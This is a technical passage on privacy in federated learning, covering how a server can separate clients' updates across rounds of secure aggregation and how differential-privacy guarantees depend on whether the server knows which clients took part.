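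| Clients | Rounds | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.2$ | $q = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 256 | 512 | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| 512 | 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Less frequent sampling makes the search easier. A client that took part once in a block of ten rounds has ten possible participation records, while one that took part four times has 210. Some failures come from the solver's limit of ten minutes per client. With 512 clients and $q = 0.4$, for example, recovery fell to 3% when Lam and colleagues gave the solver 4,096 rounds, because the larger problem took too long. More computing time would reduce the protection that high sampling rates provide.

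Removing some of the statistics is only a partial defence. With 128 clients and 512 rounds, Lam and colleagues recovered the whole matrix after discarding 70% of the counts.

### What separation adds to gradient inversion

Lam and colleagues then tried to reconstruct images. Each client had one small colour photograph and sent its exact gradient from a fully connected network.

| Clients in the sum | PSNR |
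|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5 dB |
| 2 | 18.8 dB |
| 4 | 13.9 dB |
| 32 | 6.1 dB |

If clients' updates do not change between rounds, the server can separate the sum and recover each client's exact gradient, however many clients took part. This puts the server back in the situation described in the first row. A score of 36.5 dB means a typical pixel is off by about 1.5% of the full range, while at 6.1 dB it is off by half the range.

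The improvement is smaller with federated averaging. When each client made four passes over 64 images, the score was 16.0 dB for one client's update and 13.3 dB for a sum of ten. It was 18.6 dB after the updates of 100 clients were separated. Averaging over many rounds may explain why a separated update scored higher than one client's original update, but these scores are for the best-matching images, so the 2.6 dB gap could be due to chance.

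Separating the updates also lets the server link what it learns to a particular client. In another test, clients trained a gender classifier on photographs of faces, and Lam and colleagues tried to infer whether a client's photographs included many people of a particular race. The attack quickly became less accurate on summed updates as the number of clients grew. It remained accurate on separated updates, and the server could tell which client had those photographs.

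### Frozen models and normal training

In most of these tests, a malicious server sends out the same model in every round. Using this frozen model with 100 clients, 200 rounds and a 10% sampling rate, Lam and colleagues recovered the whole participation matrix in most settings, often even when clients made 64 passes over their data.

They also tested an honest-but-curious server, which updated the model normally. They kept the same numbers of clients and rounds but lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001. The outcome depended on the amount of local training, which they describe by the number of passes, the batch size and the number of images. If these are converted into local steps per round, a simple pattern holds in all six combinations of dataset and batch size.

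| Local steps per round | Share of the matrix recovered |
|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

A client with 64 images and batches of eight takes eight steps per pass, so recovery was complete after two passes and failed entirely by eight passes. At the original learning rate of 0.01, recovery usually failed even with little local training. More local training changes the global model faster, so each client's update changes more between rounds.

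These figures measure how well the server can find a hidden matrix. A server that already knows who took part can skip that search, but the same changes in the updates make its least-squares estimates less accurate.

### Inferring one fact about each client

A server that needs one fact about each client does not have to recover whole updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* describes a method called PROLIN that an honest-but-curious server can use while the model trains normally. To test whether clients have a particular image, the server does the following:

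1. It collects images similar to the clients' and computes updates from batches with and without the target image. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish them, which produces a weighted sum of the update's entries as a score.
2. It applies the same weights to each round's aggregate. The score of a sum equals the sum of the scores, so this gives the cohort's total score.
3. It estimates each client's average score by least squares, with a penalty on large values to limit the effect of noise.
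4. It finds the most likely set of clients with the image, given those averages and the range of scores it expects in each round.

This leaves one unknown per client instead of one for every model parameter, so errors have less opportunity to accumulate. The experiments used 50 clients, five of which had the target image, and ran for 300 rounds with ten clients in each. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that had the image with the share of clients with the image that the server flagged. PROLIN peaked at 86% in one setting and 79% in another. A version of Lam and colleagues' approach, which separates whole updates first, peaked at 83% in the second setting but then quickly became less accurate.

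According to the paper, PROLIN needs about $2N$ rounds to converge, and any method needs at least $N$. Yet the older approach reached its 83% at round 20, with 50 clients. Solving the full system requires at least $N$ rounds, but useful inference can begin earlier, when updates are large and a single image noticeably affects them.

These conditions favour the server. It already has the target image, and some of the simulated clients had as few as 25 images each. All the methods became less accurate as clients' datasets grew, because one image then has less influence on the update. They also struggled with more clients. In a related test, the server looked for clients that were sabotaging training, using the same 300 rounds each time. Plain least squares on the scores achieved an F1 score of 83% with 50 clients and 24% with 200. PROLIN declined less. (The ability to identify saboteurs is useful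 in itself, since secure aggregation otherwise protects them too.)

### Which systems have enough rounds

The ratio of rounds to clients differs greatly between these experiments and large deployments.

| System | Clients | Rounds | Rounds per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example B | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Example A | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Test by So and colleagues | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Tests of normal training by Lam and colleagues | 100 | 200 | 2 |
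| PROLIN | 50 | 300 | 6 |
| A consortium of 20 hospitals | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Example A would need five times as many rounds to solve the full system, and example B would need 500 times as many. If the server in the consortium draws ten hospitals per round, the least-squares formula gives an error variance of $0.22\tau^2$, so the server would know each hospital's average update more precisely than it could from a single ordinary update.

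Comparing rounds can weaken secure aggregation even when there are too few rounds for full recovery. In the Gaussian toy model, with updates that never change, the server can estimate a client's update after $T < N$ rounds about as accurately as it could from a single sum of that update and $N/T - 1 $ others. In example A, this means four other updates, compared with 99 in a single cohort. The average client there appears in 20 different sums, and combining them reinforces its own update while diluting the others. In example B, the number falls from 999 to 499.

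Example A is probably much safer than this in practice, because its 200 rounds span all of training and updates change a great deal over that time. Only the part of an update that persists from round to round accumulates. That part might reflect a hospital's unusual mix of diagnoses, for example, while the traces of particular images in a batch average out.

Suimon and colleagues dismiss a related attack that also solves linear equations. It requires the server to send an unchanged model to the same client for hundreds of rounds, which they consider unrealistic when the server draws new clients at random each round. The attacks described here are also limited because they need an unchanged model, but redrawing the clients does not stop them because it provides the different equations they need.

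In special cases the server needs far fewer than $N$ rounds. If 19 of 20 hospitals take part in one round and all 20 in the next, subtracting the first sum from the second gives the additional hospital's update plus the changes in the other 19. In the notation above, the error has a variance of $39\tau^2$, so the attack works only if updates barely change between the two rounds. The server could also look for a period of training in which only a few clients took part. If 80 phones supplied every update in 100 rounds, the server has to separate the updates of only those 80 clients, however large the population.

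### Selecting clients in fixed groups

So and colleagues propose a selection rule that stops the server from separating individual clients, however many rounds it observes. The server divides the clients into permanent groups and always selects or omits a whole group. With $N = 8$, $K = 4$ and groups of two, the groups are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. The server draws two groups per round, which allows six different cohorts:

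$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0 \\ 1&1&0&0&1&1&0&0 \\ 1&1&0&0&0&0&1&1 \\ 0&0&1&1&1&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&1&0&0&1&1 \\ 0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The proof relies on clients in the same group having identical columns. No matter how the server adds and subtracts the rows, clients 1 and 2 have the same coefficient, so it can obtain multiples of $x_1 + x_2$ but never $x_1$ alone. Nonlinear calculations do not help, because every sum depends on the two updates only through $x_1 + x_2$.

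The proof covers the case where each client's update stays the same in every round. So and colleagues require that any combination of sums the server can form consists of groups of at least $G$ clients, with equal weights within each group. They prove that only selection in fixed groups can guarantee this, and that for $K \le N/2$ no scheme allows more cohorts than theirs. A weaker requirement would forbid only combinations that contain fewer than $G$ clients. With $G = 2$, the server could then obtain $x_1 + 0.01x_2$, which is nearly $x_1$. A follow-up, *On Multi-Round Privacy in Federated Learning*, considers this weaker requirement.

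Grouping guarantees only that the server cannot separate the updates within a group. In the example, the server can still solve for all four group totals, and a group of two hides each member no better than a cohort of two. If client 2 colludes with the server, client 1 has no protection. In the toy model, the number of other clients that hide an update in the long run is the larger of $N/T - 1$ and $G - 1$. Groups of up to five therefore add no protection in example A, while groups of ten would raise the number from four to nine. In example B, groups would help only if they had more than 500 members.

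Larger groups are also available less often. If each client is unavailable with probability $p$, independently of the others, a whole group is available with probability $(1-p)^G$. The server has to skip the round if fewer than $K/G$ groups are available. So and colleagues tested the rule on small colour photographs with 120 clients and 12 per round. The table gives their accuracy results, along with the share of skipped rounds calculated for $p = 0.3$, the average in their test with similar data across clients.

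| Selection | Possible cohorts | Rounds skipped | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about $10^{16}$ | practically none | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Random, favouring clients with the fewest rounds | about $10^{16}$ | practically none | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Groups of 3 | 91,390 | 0.01% | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Groups of 4 | 4,060 | 1.4% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| Groups of 6 | 190 | 30% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
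| Groups of 12 | 10 | 87% | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Selecting clients in groups of up to six barely reduced accuracy. When most of each client's images came from one category, it gave better accuracy than plain random selection. This advantage probably comes from favouring clients that have taken part less often, since favouring them without using groups worked slightly better. Groups of 12 did badly because the server could rarely assemble a complete group.

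The scheme suits hospitals much better than phones. If 20 hospitals are split into four groups of five and each hospital is available 95% of the time, a server that draws two groups per round would skip about 4% of rounds. If phones are each available half the time, independently of one another, a group of ten would be fully available in only one of every 1,024 rounds on average.

So and colleagues model client availability before selection but not dropout afterwards. If client 2 drops out after selection and the server accepts the remaining sum, that sum includes client 1's update without client 2's, and the guarantee fails. To preserve the guarantee, the server would have to discard the whole group's contribution or abandon the round. At a dropout rate of 8%, within the range that Google reported for phones in 2019, a cohort of 12 would lose at least one member in 63% of rounds.

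A small consortium can avoid the attack more simply by having every member join every round, which amounts to a single group of size $N$. It still has to handle absences, for example by waiting until everyone is available.

### Guarantees and attacks in 2026

Recent protocols are still designed to hide individual updates while revealing each round's sum. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) includes a proof of security over multiple rounds that relies on fresh random values in each round. The servers therefore learn nothing by comparing encrypted messages across rounds, but they still receive every sum, and the linear-system attack needs only those sums and the participation record. *DisAgg* likewise guarantees that the server and a limited number of colluding clients learn nothing beyond the sum of the honest clients' updates, and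 its server draws clients at random in each round. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, warns that sums remain open to differencing without protection across rounds.

*DIST-FL* (2026) describes a version of the attack that does not depend on stable updates. A sealed processor combines the clients' updates so that the server sees only the result, but a malicious server can rerun the round without one client. In the three-client example, the full sum is 12 and the sum without client 1 is 8, so client 1 sent 4. Both runs use the same updates, so changes between rounds add no noise.

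The paper demonstrates this with 50 clients and Krum, an aggregation rule that resists sabotage by choosing one client's update as the result. The server removes clients one at a time until the output changes, which identifies the client that sent the chosen update. It then excludes that client and repeats the process with the others until it has every update. Selecting clients in fixed groups would not prevent this, because the malicious server ignores the groups. The sealed processor would have to be designed not to aggregate the same updates twice.

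Clients can also add noise before aggregation, as in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026). Noise makes the equations inexact even when updates never change, but least squares averages it out over many rounds. The paper therefore accounts for privacy loss over the whole run. If each round has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ differential privacy, its simplest bound for $T$ rounds is $(T\varepsilon, T\delta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per round, this bounds the total $\varepsilon$ for the 200 rounds of example A at 20.

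## Differential privacy and the secrecy of the sample

Random noise can limit what the server learns from any number of sums. Many calculations of $\varepsilon$ also rely on client sampling to strengthen the privacy guarantee, but the server normally knows which clients took part.

### Clipping the updates and adding noise

Before any noise is of use, each client has to clip its update to a length of at most $C$:

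$$\bar\Delta_i = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

With $C = 1$, an update of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. An update shorter than 1 stays as it is. Replacing one client's update with zeros then changes the cohort's sum by at most $C$, provided that every client has the same weight. (Under the usual weighting by dataset size, a large hospital could change the sum by many times $C$.)

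The sum then needs Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every entry, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The server can add this noise, each client can add enough noise to protect its own update separately, or the cohort can produce the noise jointly. For example A, with cohorts of 100 and $\sigma = 5$, the three options compare as follows.

| Who adds the noise | Noise from each client | Noise in the sum | What the server sees |
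|---|---|---|---|
| The server | none | $5C$ | The exact sum or updates |
| Each client separately | $5C$ | $50C$ | Noisy individual updates |
| The cohort jointly | $0.5C$ | $5C$ | Only the noisy sum |

As with the Gboard models, noise that the server adds itself gives clients no protection against the server.

Clients that each add enough noise to protect themselves need not trust anyone, but the sum is less accurate. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so the sum over 100 clients has ten times as much noise as a single client adds. In example B, with cohorts of 1,000, the factor is about 32.

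Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, use the joint method. Each of the $K$ clients in a cohort adds noise with $1/K$ of the required variance, and secure aggregation shows the server only the total. One client's noise is too small to protect it alone, so the guarantee depends on secure aggregation and on the other clients' noise. If ten clients in a cohort of 100 drop out, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 5%. Colluding clients could also leave out their noise on purpose.

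Secure aggregation adds integers that wrap around at a limit, so it is incompatible with ordinary Gaussian noise, which is continuous. Agarwal and colleagues instead use Skellam noise, the difference between two independent Poisson counts. When each client adds a share of Skellam noise, the total is also exactly Skellam, whereas the sum of rounded Gaussians is not itself a rounded Gaussian. In their tests, Skellam noise was about as accurate as Gaussian noise, as long as the messages had enough bits.

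### Why hiding the cohort strengthens the guarantee

Suppose training on a cohort satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ client-level differential privacy, and the server selects each client independently with probability $q$. Let $P_1$ be the probability of a set of outcomes $O$ when a given client is in the cohort, and $P_0$ the probability when the client is not. The guarantee for the cohort means that $P_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} P_0 + \delta$.

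An observer who does not know whether the client took part sees a mixture of the two cases:

$$\Pr[O] = (1-q)P_0 + qP_1 \le \left(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right) P_0 + q\delta$$

If the client had never joined the population, the probability would simply be $P_0$. The mixture therefore satisfies differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right), \qquad \delta' = q\delta$$

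(The same calculation in the other direction gives a smaller bound.) At $\varepsilon = 1$, $\varepsilon'$ is 0.159 for $q = 0.1$ and 0.0017 for $q = 0.001$, the sampling rate in example B.

For small $\varepsilon$, the rule roughly multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $q$, but it helps much less when the original guarantee is weak. At $\varepsilon = 7$ and $q = 0.1$, $\varepsilon'$ is still 4.7, because an outcome that occurs 1,100 times as often when the client takes part is strong evidence that it did, even if it had only a 10% chance of taking part.

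### When the observer knows the cohort

If the observer also sees a participation bit (1 if the client took part, 0 if it did not), differential privacy can no longer hide whether the client belongs to the population, because only members can have a bit of 1. The two datasets being compared must therefore both include the client, but with different data. For example, the client might hold its real records in one dataset and no records in the other, where it sends zeros.

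If the bit is 0, the client's data had no effect and the two datasets produce the same outcomes. If the bit is 1, the original guarantee applies in full. Split $O$ into $O_0$, the outcomes with bit 0, and $O_1$, those with bit 1. With primes for probabilities under the second dataset, this gives

$$\Pr[O] = (1-q)P_0(O_0) + qP_1(O_1) \le (1-q)P_0(O_0) + q\left(e^{\varepsilon} P_1'(O_1) + \delta\right) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr{}'[O] + q\delta$$

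So $\varepsilon$ stays at 1, and only $\delta$ shrinks, to $q\delta$. No better bound on $\varepsilon$ is possible in general, because the observer can look at the rounds in which the bit is 1.

The smaller $\delta$, like the expected leakage per round, is an average taken before the draw. Once the server has selected a client, the original $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ apply to that client.

### The cost over many rounds

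Adding up $\varepsilon$ round by round greatly overstates the total privacy loss when the noise is Gaussian. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses a more suitable measure, $\mu$. A procedure has $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy if using its output to tell two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean $\mu$, both with variance 1. An observer who initially considers the two datasets equally likely can then guess the right one with probability at most $\Phi(\mu/2)$, which is 50% at $\mu = 0$ and 69% at $\mu = 1$.

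A round with noise multiplier $\sigma$ has $\mu = 1/\sigma$ for a client that the observer knows took part. Over several rounds the squares add up, so $m$ known participations give

$$\mu_{\text{known}} = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sigma}$$

On average $m = qT$. For a hidden cohort, *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) derives an approximation that becomes exact as the number of rounds grows while $q\sqrt{T}$ stays the same:

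$$\mu_{\text{hidden}} \approx q\sqrt{T}\sqrt{e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1} \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

The last step holds when $\sigma$ is well above 1. The formula assumes that the server selects clients independently, so the figures below are for a version of example A in which it does so instead of drawing exactly 100 clients.

A fair comparison with full participation must keep the noise in the average the same. A sum over 1,000 clients is ten times as large as a sum over 100, so it can have ten times as much noise, and the noise multiplier rises from 5 to 50.

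| Example A, 200 rounds | Noise multiplier | $\mu$ | Best guess correct | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, cohort hidden | 5 | 0.29 | 56% | 1.07 |
| Sampling, cohort known, 20 participations | 5 | 0.89 | 67% | 3.85 |
| Full participation | 50 | 0.28 | 56% | 1.06 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from noise that the server can ignore. Suppose a client shifts the sum by $C$ in a known direction in each round it joins. An observer who does not know which rounds those were has to add up all 200, which gives a signal of $20C$ and noise of $5C\sqrt{200} = 71C$. The server adds up only the 20 rounds the client joined, so the signal is still $20C$ but the noise falls to $5C\sqrt{20} = 22C$.

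Knowing the cohort therefore raises $\mu$ by a factor of roughly $1/\sqrt{q}$, which is 3.2 in example A and 32 in example B. To restore the original protection, clients would have to increase the noise multiplier by the same factor, from 5 to about 16 in example A and about 158 in example B.

Hidden sampling and full participation give nearly the same privacy. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that this holds in general over many rounds, where sampling at rate $q$ with noise multiplier $\sigma$ behaves like full participation with noise multiplier $\sigma/q$. Sampling therefore saves computation and bandwidth without weakening privacy, provided that nobody learns the cohort. If the server does learn it, full participation protects privacy better for the same number of rounds and the same noise in the average.

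When there is little noise, sampling gives weaker privacy than full participation, even if the cohort stays hidden. Under the approximation, $\mu$ is 31% higher than with full participation at $\sigma = 1$ and 3.7 times as high at $\sigma = 0.5$. Very small cohorts tend to have this problem because adding more than a little noise to their sums makes the average useless.

When the cohort is known, $\mu$ also varies from client to client. In example A, most clients take part between 16 and 24 times, which gives them a $\mu$ between 0.80 and 0.98. In example B, the average client takes part twice and has a $\mu$ of 0.28, but a client that happens to take part ten times has a $\mu$ of 0.63. When the cohort is hidden, every client in example B has a $\mu$ of about 0.009.

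### An experiment with hidden and known participation

Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, calculated how much noise each situation requires. In their scheme, each client decides at random whether to take part, and those that do pick a random sample of their own records. The scheme protects single records, not whole clients, so it clips each record's gradient to a length of $C = 1$. The server is trusted and adds the noise, and the observers are other clients and people who see the models.

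The experiments used about 698,000 images of handwritten characters, divided among the clients in two ways, with a privacy target of $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ per round.

| | Many small clients | Few large clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 23,264 | 697 |
| Records per client | 30 | 1,000 |
| Client sampling rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Sampling rate within a client | 10% | 0.1% |
| Noise needed, participation hidden | 1.065 | 0.646 |
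| Noise needed, participation known | 7.65 | 0.873 |
| Noise needed, no client sampling | 22.4 | 1.103 |

With many small clients, revealing who took part makes the required noise about seven times as large. The difference is smaller with few large clients, because most of the randomness then comes from sampling within each client.

Sampling within a client stays hidden in all three cases. An observer who knows that a hospital took part still does not know which of its patients were in the batch. This form of amplification can therefore hold against a curious server, but only for single records and only if noise is added to the updates before the server sees them.

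When everybody knows who took part, client sampling still reduces the noise from 22.4 to 7.65, entirely because it permits a larger $\delta$ for the clients that took part. Rearranging the theorem for known participation gives the result derived above, that client sampling leaves $\varepsilon$ the same as with local sampling alone and multiplies $\delta$ by $q$. With $q = 0.001$, a target of $\delta = 10^{-6}$ therefore permits $\delta = 0.001$ for a client that did take part.

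The figure of 22.4 also makes full participation look worse than it is. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz used batches of 70 records on average in every experiment. If all 23,264 clients took part and each used 10% of its records, a batch would contain about 70,000 records, and noise of 22.4 would be tiny relative to that. When Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz instead fixed the overall share of records used per round, the guarantee was strongest when every client took part and all the sampling was done locally.

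Hiding the participation list does not always conceal who participated. When each record is clipped separately, a client that contributes many records can move the sum a long way, and an observer may recognise its presence from the model alone. Once participating clients used more than about ten records each on average, hidden participation required almost as much noise as known participation. Clipping a client's whole update avoids this problem.

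When the server is untrusted, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz have each client add its own noise, and they suggest a way to conceal which clients took part. They say that without this concealment, only the weaker privacy guarantee for known participation applies.

### Which observer a published guarantee covers

Agarwal and colleagues designed their joint noise so that clients would not have to trust the server with exact sums. Yet the $\varepsilon$ values in their experiments rely on amplification by subsampling. They acknowledge in an appendix that the server selects the clients and that hiding their identities from it may not be possible. They add that the guarantee does apply to outside analysts who request the trained model.

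One of their experiments also shows how much a small $\varepsilon$ can depend on the assumed sampling rate. It treats 715 speaking roles from Shakespeare's plays as clients and samples 100 in each round, a rate of 14%. A small $\varepsilon$ is hard to achieve with so few clients, so they calculate privacy for a hypothetical million clients, which reduces the rate to 0.01%. With the same noise, this lowers $\mu$ for a hidden cohort by a factor of roughly 1,400. The result applies to the hypothetical larger deployment, not to the 715 roles.

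Some recent work specifies an observer against whom amplification is valid. *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026) defines privacy for clients who trust the server but not the analysts who receive its results. Girgis, Data and colleagues (2020), in *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning*, combine client sampling with a service that removes senders' identities from messages before the server sees them. They model client selection as random and ignore practical influences such as availability and time of day.

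Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their work on groups of clients with different privacy budgets. Their server is curious, draws the cohort itself and sees only noisy sums. Yet Xu and colleagues require a noise variance of only

$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{7q^2T\left(\varepsilon + 2\ln(1/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The factor $q^2T$ would be enough if the cohort were hidden, but a known cohort needs variance proportional to $qT$. In their experiment with 6,000 clients and 50 rounds, the group with a budget of $\varepsilon = 1.5$ has a sampling rate of 1.89%, and the formula gives a minimum noise multiplier of about 1.07. If the server knows that one of these clients took part in a single round, $\mu$ is already 0.93, equivalent to $\varepsilon = 3.6$ at the same $\delta$. By this calculation, the stated budget does not hold against the server, which their attack model includes as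 an adversary.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, note that a server that selects the clients always knows who took part. They therefore let each client decide for itself whether to take part, with a probability that the server does not know. Their amplification result assumes that the server sees only the aggregate and the number of messages. They also bound the total privacy loss from one client's own noisy messages, and this bound grows with $\sqrt{qT}$, just as $\mu$ does for a known cohort.

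Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, prove separate record-level guarantees for different observers. The guarantee is of order $\varepsilon$ for third parties who see the models, and of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/q}$ for the server. With the numbers of example A, the server's figure is 100 times as large. A factor of ten arises because the server receives each client's update separately, without the noise of the other 99 clients. The remaining factor of ten is $1/q$ and reflects the server's knowledge of the cohort, as one would expect from an analysis that allows for a client taking part in every round.

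*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) gives a privacy guarantee against an honest-but-curious server that colludes with malicious participants. The required noise variance is proportional to $T$, and its formula contains no sampling rate, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping the cohort secret.

Having each client take part in a fixed number of randomly chosen rounds could help against both kinds of observer. Dong, Chen and Ozgur (2025) study this rule in *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* and find amplification similar to or stronger than that from independent selection. The amplification doesn't protect against a server that records the rounds, but the fixed number still helps because no client can take part far more often than the others by chance. In example A, every client would take part exactly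 20 times and have a $\mu$ of 0.89.

### How noise limits reconstruction

The noise needed to prevent gradient inversion is much smaller than the noise needed to hide a single fact. In an extreme case of example A, a client's clipped update is a copy of one small colour photograph, and the client sends the same copy each time. The photograph's 3,072 pixel values form a vector of length $C$, so a typical value is about $C/55$. The server is assumed to know the cohort in every round and every other client's update.

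The server subtracts the other updates from the 20 sums that contain the photograph and averages the results. Each pixel still has noise of $5C/\sqrt{20} \approx 1.1C$, about 60 times the size of a typical pixel value, so the picture is unrecognisable. But if the server has the photograph and is only testing whether the client sent it, it can combine all 3,072 pixels into one comparison. The signal is then $C$ and the noise is $1.1C$, which gives the ratio $\mu$ of 0.89 in the table.

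Information theory limits what the server can learn, whatever attack it uses. Because the update's length is at most $C$, the server learns at most $1/(2\sigma^2)$ nats about the client's data from each noisy sum, even if it knows everything else. After 20 participations at $\sigma = 5$, the total is at most 0.4 nats, or 0.58 bits. Hiding the cohort would lower this limit to about 0.06 bits. In the Gaussian toy model without added noise, the same client revealed about 100,000 nats.

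Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, turn such limits into a minimum reconstruction error. They compare an attack with the best guess that somebody could make from the population alone, without seeing the model. If training reveals $\gamma$ bits about a record that varies equally in $k$ independent directions and follows a normal distribution, their bound becomes

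$$\frac{\text{error of the attack}}{\text{error of the best guess}} \ge 2^{-\gamma/k}$$

Ten bits of information about a record with ten such directions could halve the attack's error. With 0.58 bits and 100 directions, the error would be at least 99.6% of that from guessing alone.

Real images do not follow a normal distribution, so Bourne and Allison estimate the initial uncertainty from sample images. They can measure error in pixels or in features that match human perception of similarity. On four image collections, the bounds ruled out perfect reconstruction on average even at some values of $\varepsilon$ above 10. The bounds also cover attacks that use a strong prior, such as a generative model, which several earlier bounds exclude because they apply only to unbiased estimates.

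The adversary in this work sees the model after every step and knows all the other training records and the distribution from which the records come. However, it does not see which records are in each batch, and the calculation of $\gamma$ uses the sampling rate. The bound as stated therefore does not apply to client sampling when the server knows the cohort. Counting actual participations, as in the calculation of 0.58 bits, gives a limit that does apply.

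*From Mean to Extreme* (2024) bounds reconstruction under different assumptions. Its adversary can alter the model so that the observed gradient is itself the reconstruction, but has no prior knowledge of the data. The paper recommends testing defences on single examples, since a suitable model can separate the examples in a batch. Its analysis does not require participation to be secret, because it concerns a single observed gradient. Assuming no prior knowledge is a more serious limitation, because a real server usually knows at least what kind of images the clients hold.

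*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) calculates limits on reconstruction directly from the settings of the training algorithm and finds attacks that come close to them. Two algorithms with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. A consortium worried mainly about reconstruction should therefore calculate a bound for its own noise level and number of rounds, because relying on $\varepsilon$ alone could lead it to add far more noise than it needs.

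### Training methods that need no amplification

Amplification also requires the server to select clients with known probabilities, which phone systems rarely achieve. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues proposed DP-FTRL to avoid both problems in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021). The method is named after "follow the regularised leader", a family of algorithms that compute each new model from the running total of all earlier gradients.

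The method works because the model depends only on this running total. With fresh noise in every round, the total after 200 rounds contains 200 portions of noise. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to sums over blocks of rounds. In a run of eight rounds, the blocks are the single rounds, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and the whole run. The total for the first seven rounds is the sum of blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three portions of noise instead of seven. But each portion has to be larger, because one participation now affects up to four blocks.

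Matrix mechanisms generalise this idea. Let $G$ be a table with one round's sum of clipped updates in each row, and $A$ a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that $AG$ contains the running totals. Split $A$ into a product $A = LR$ and add independent noise $Z$ in the middle:

$$L(RG + Z) = AG + LZ$$

The result is the correct running totals plus noise that is correlated between rounds. The columns of $R$ determine how much noise privacy requires, and the rows of $L$ determine how much of it reaches the model. For two rounds, a good choice is

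$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first total then contains the noise $z_1$ and the second contains $\tfrac12 z_1 + z_2$, so the second round adds new noise and cancels half of the old noise.

The benefit grows with the number of rounds. The next table shows the largest noise in any running total when each client takes part only once, as a multiple of the noise a single round would need for the same $\mu$. The last row uses the same equal split as the two-round example, with $L = R$.

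| Method | 200 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise in every round | 14.1 | 44.7 |
| Noise on blocks of rounds | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Matrix mechanism, equal split | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Over 2,000 rounds, the matrix mechanism reduces the noise by a factor of about 13. In example B, a secret cohort would have reduced it by a factor of 32. Correlating the noise therefore achieves a good part of that reduction, and the guarantee holds even if the observer knows exactly when each client took part.

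The method does require a limit on how often clients return. Several updates from one client can fall into the same block and add up, so the noise has to cover a larger total. A minimum gap between participations limits this total. Example B suits the method well because a gap of 500 rounds allows at most four participations. In example A, clients take part about 20 times each, so the saving would be much smaller than the table suggests.

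The privacy guarantee from correlated noise still depends on who adds the noise. A server can generate it easily, but then the guarantee again holds only against people who receive the models. Clients would find it hard to generate the noise jointly, because the phones in one round do not have the noise that other phones added in the previous round. A sealed processor could store the noise and keep it from the operator.

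According to Google's 2023 paper on Gboard, the company adopted DP-FTRL for its keyboard models because the method works without uniform sampling of phones. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, published in 2025, covers the wider family of methods. These methods remain useful for systems like Google's sealed processors, for which Daly and colleagues claimed no amplification in 2026.

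## Hiding from the server who took part

A server that samples the cohort itself knows who is in it, so clients have to do the sampling to keep the cohort secret. In each round, every client can independently decide at random whether to take part, with probability $q$ of joining. Each client's decision is private until it connects, but then the server can see who sent an update and who didn't.

Flipping its own coin to decide whether to take part does let a client calculate its privacy loss without knowing how many others were available or participated, as Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz point out.

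### Dummy messages

A client that flips a coin to decide whether to take part can hide the result by sending a message either way. When the server is untrusted, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz suggest that selected clients send a noisy update and all others send pure noise. If there is enough noise, the server cannot tell which messages contain an update.

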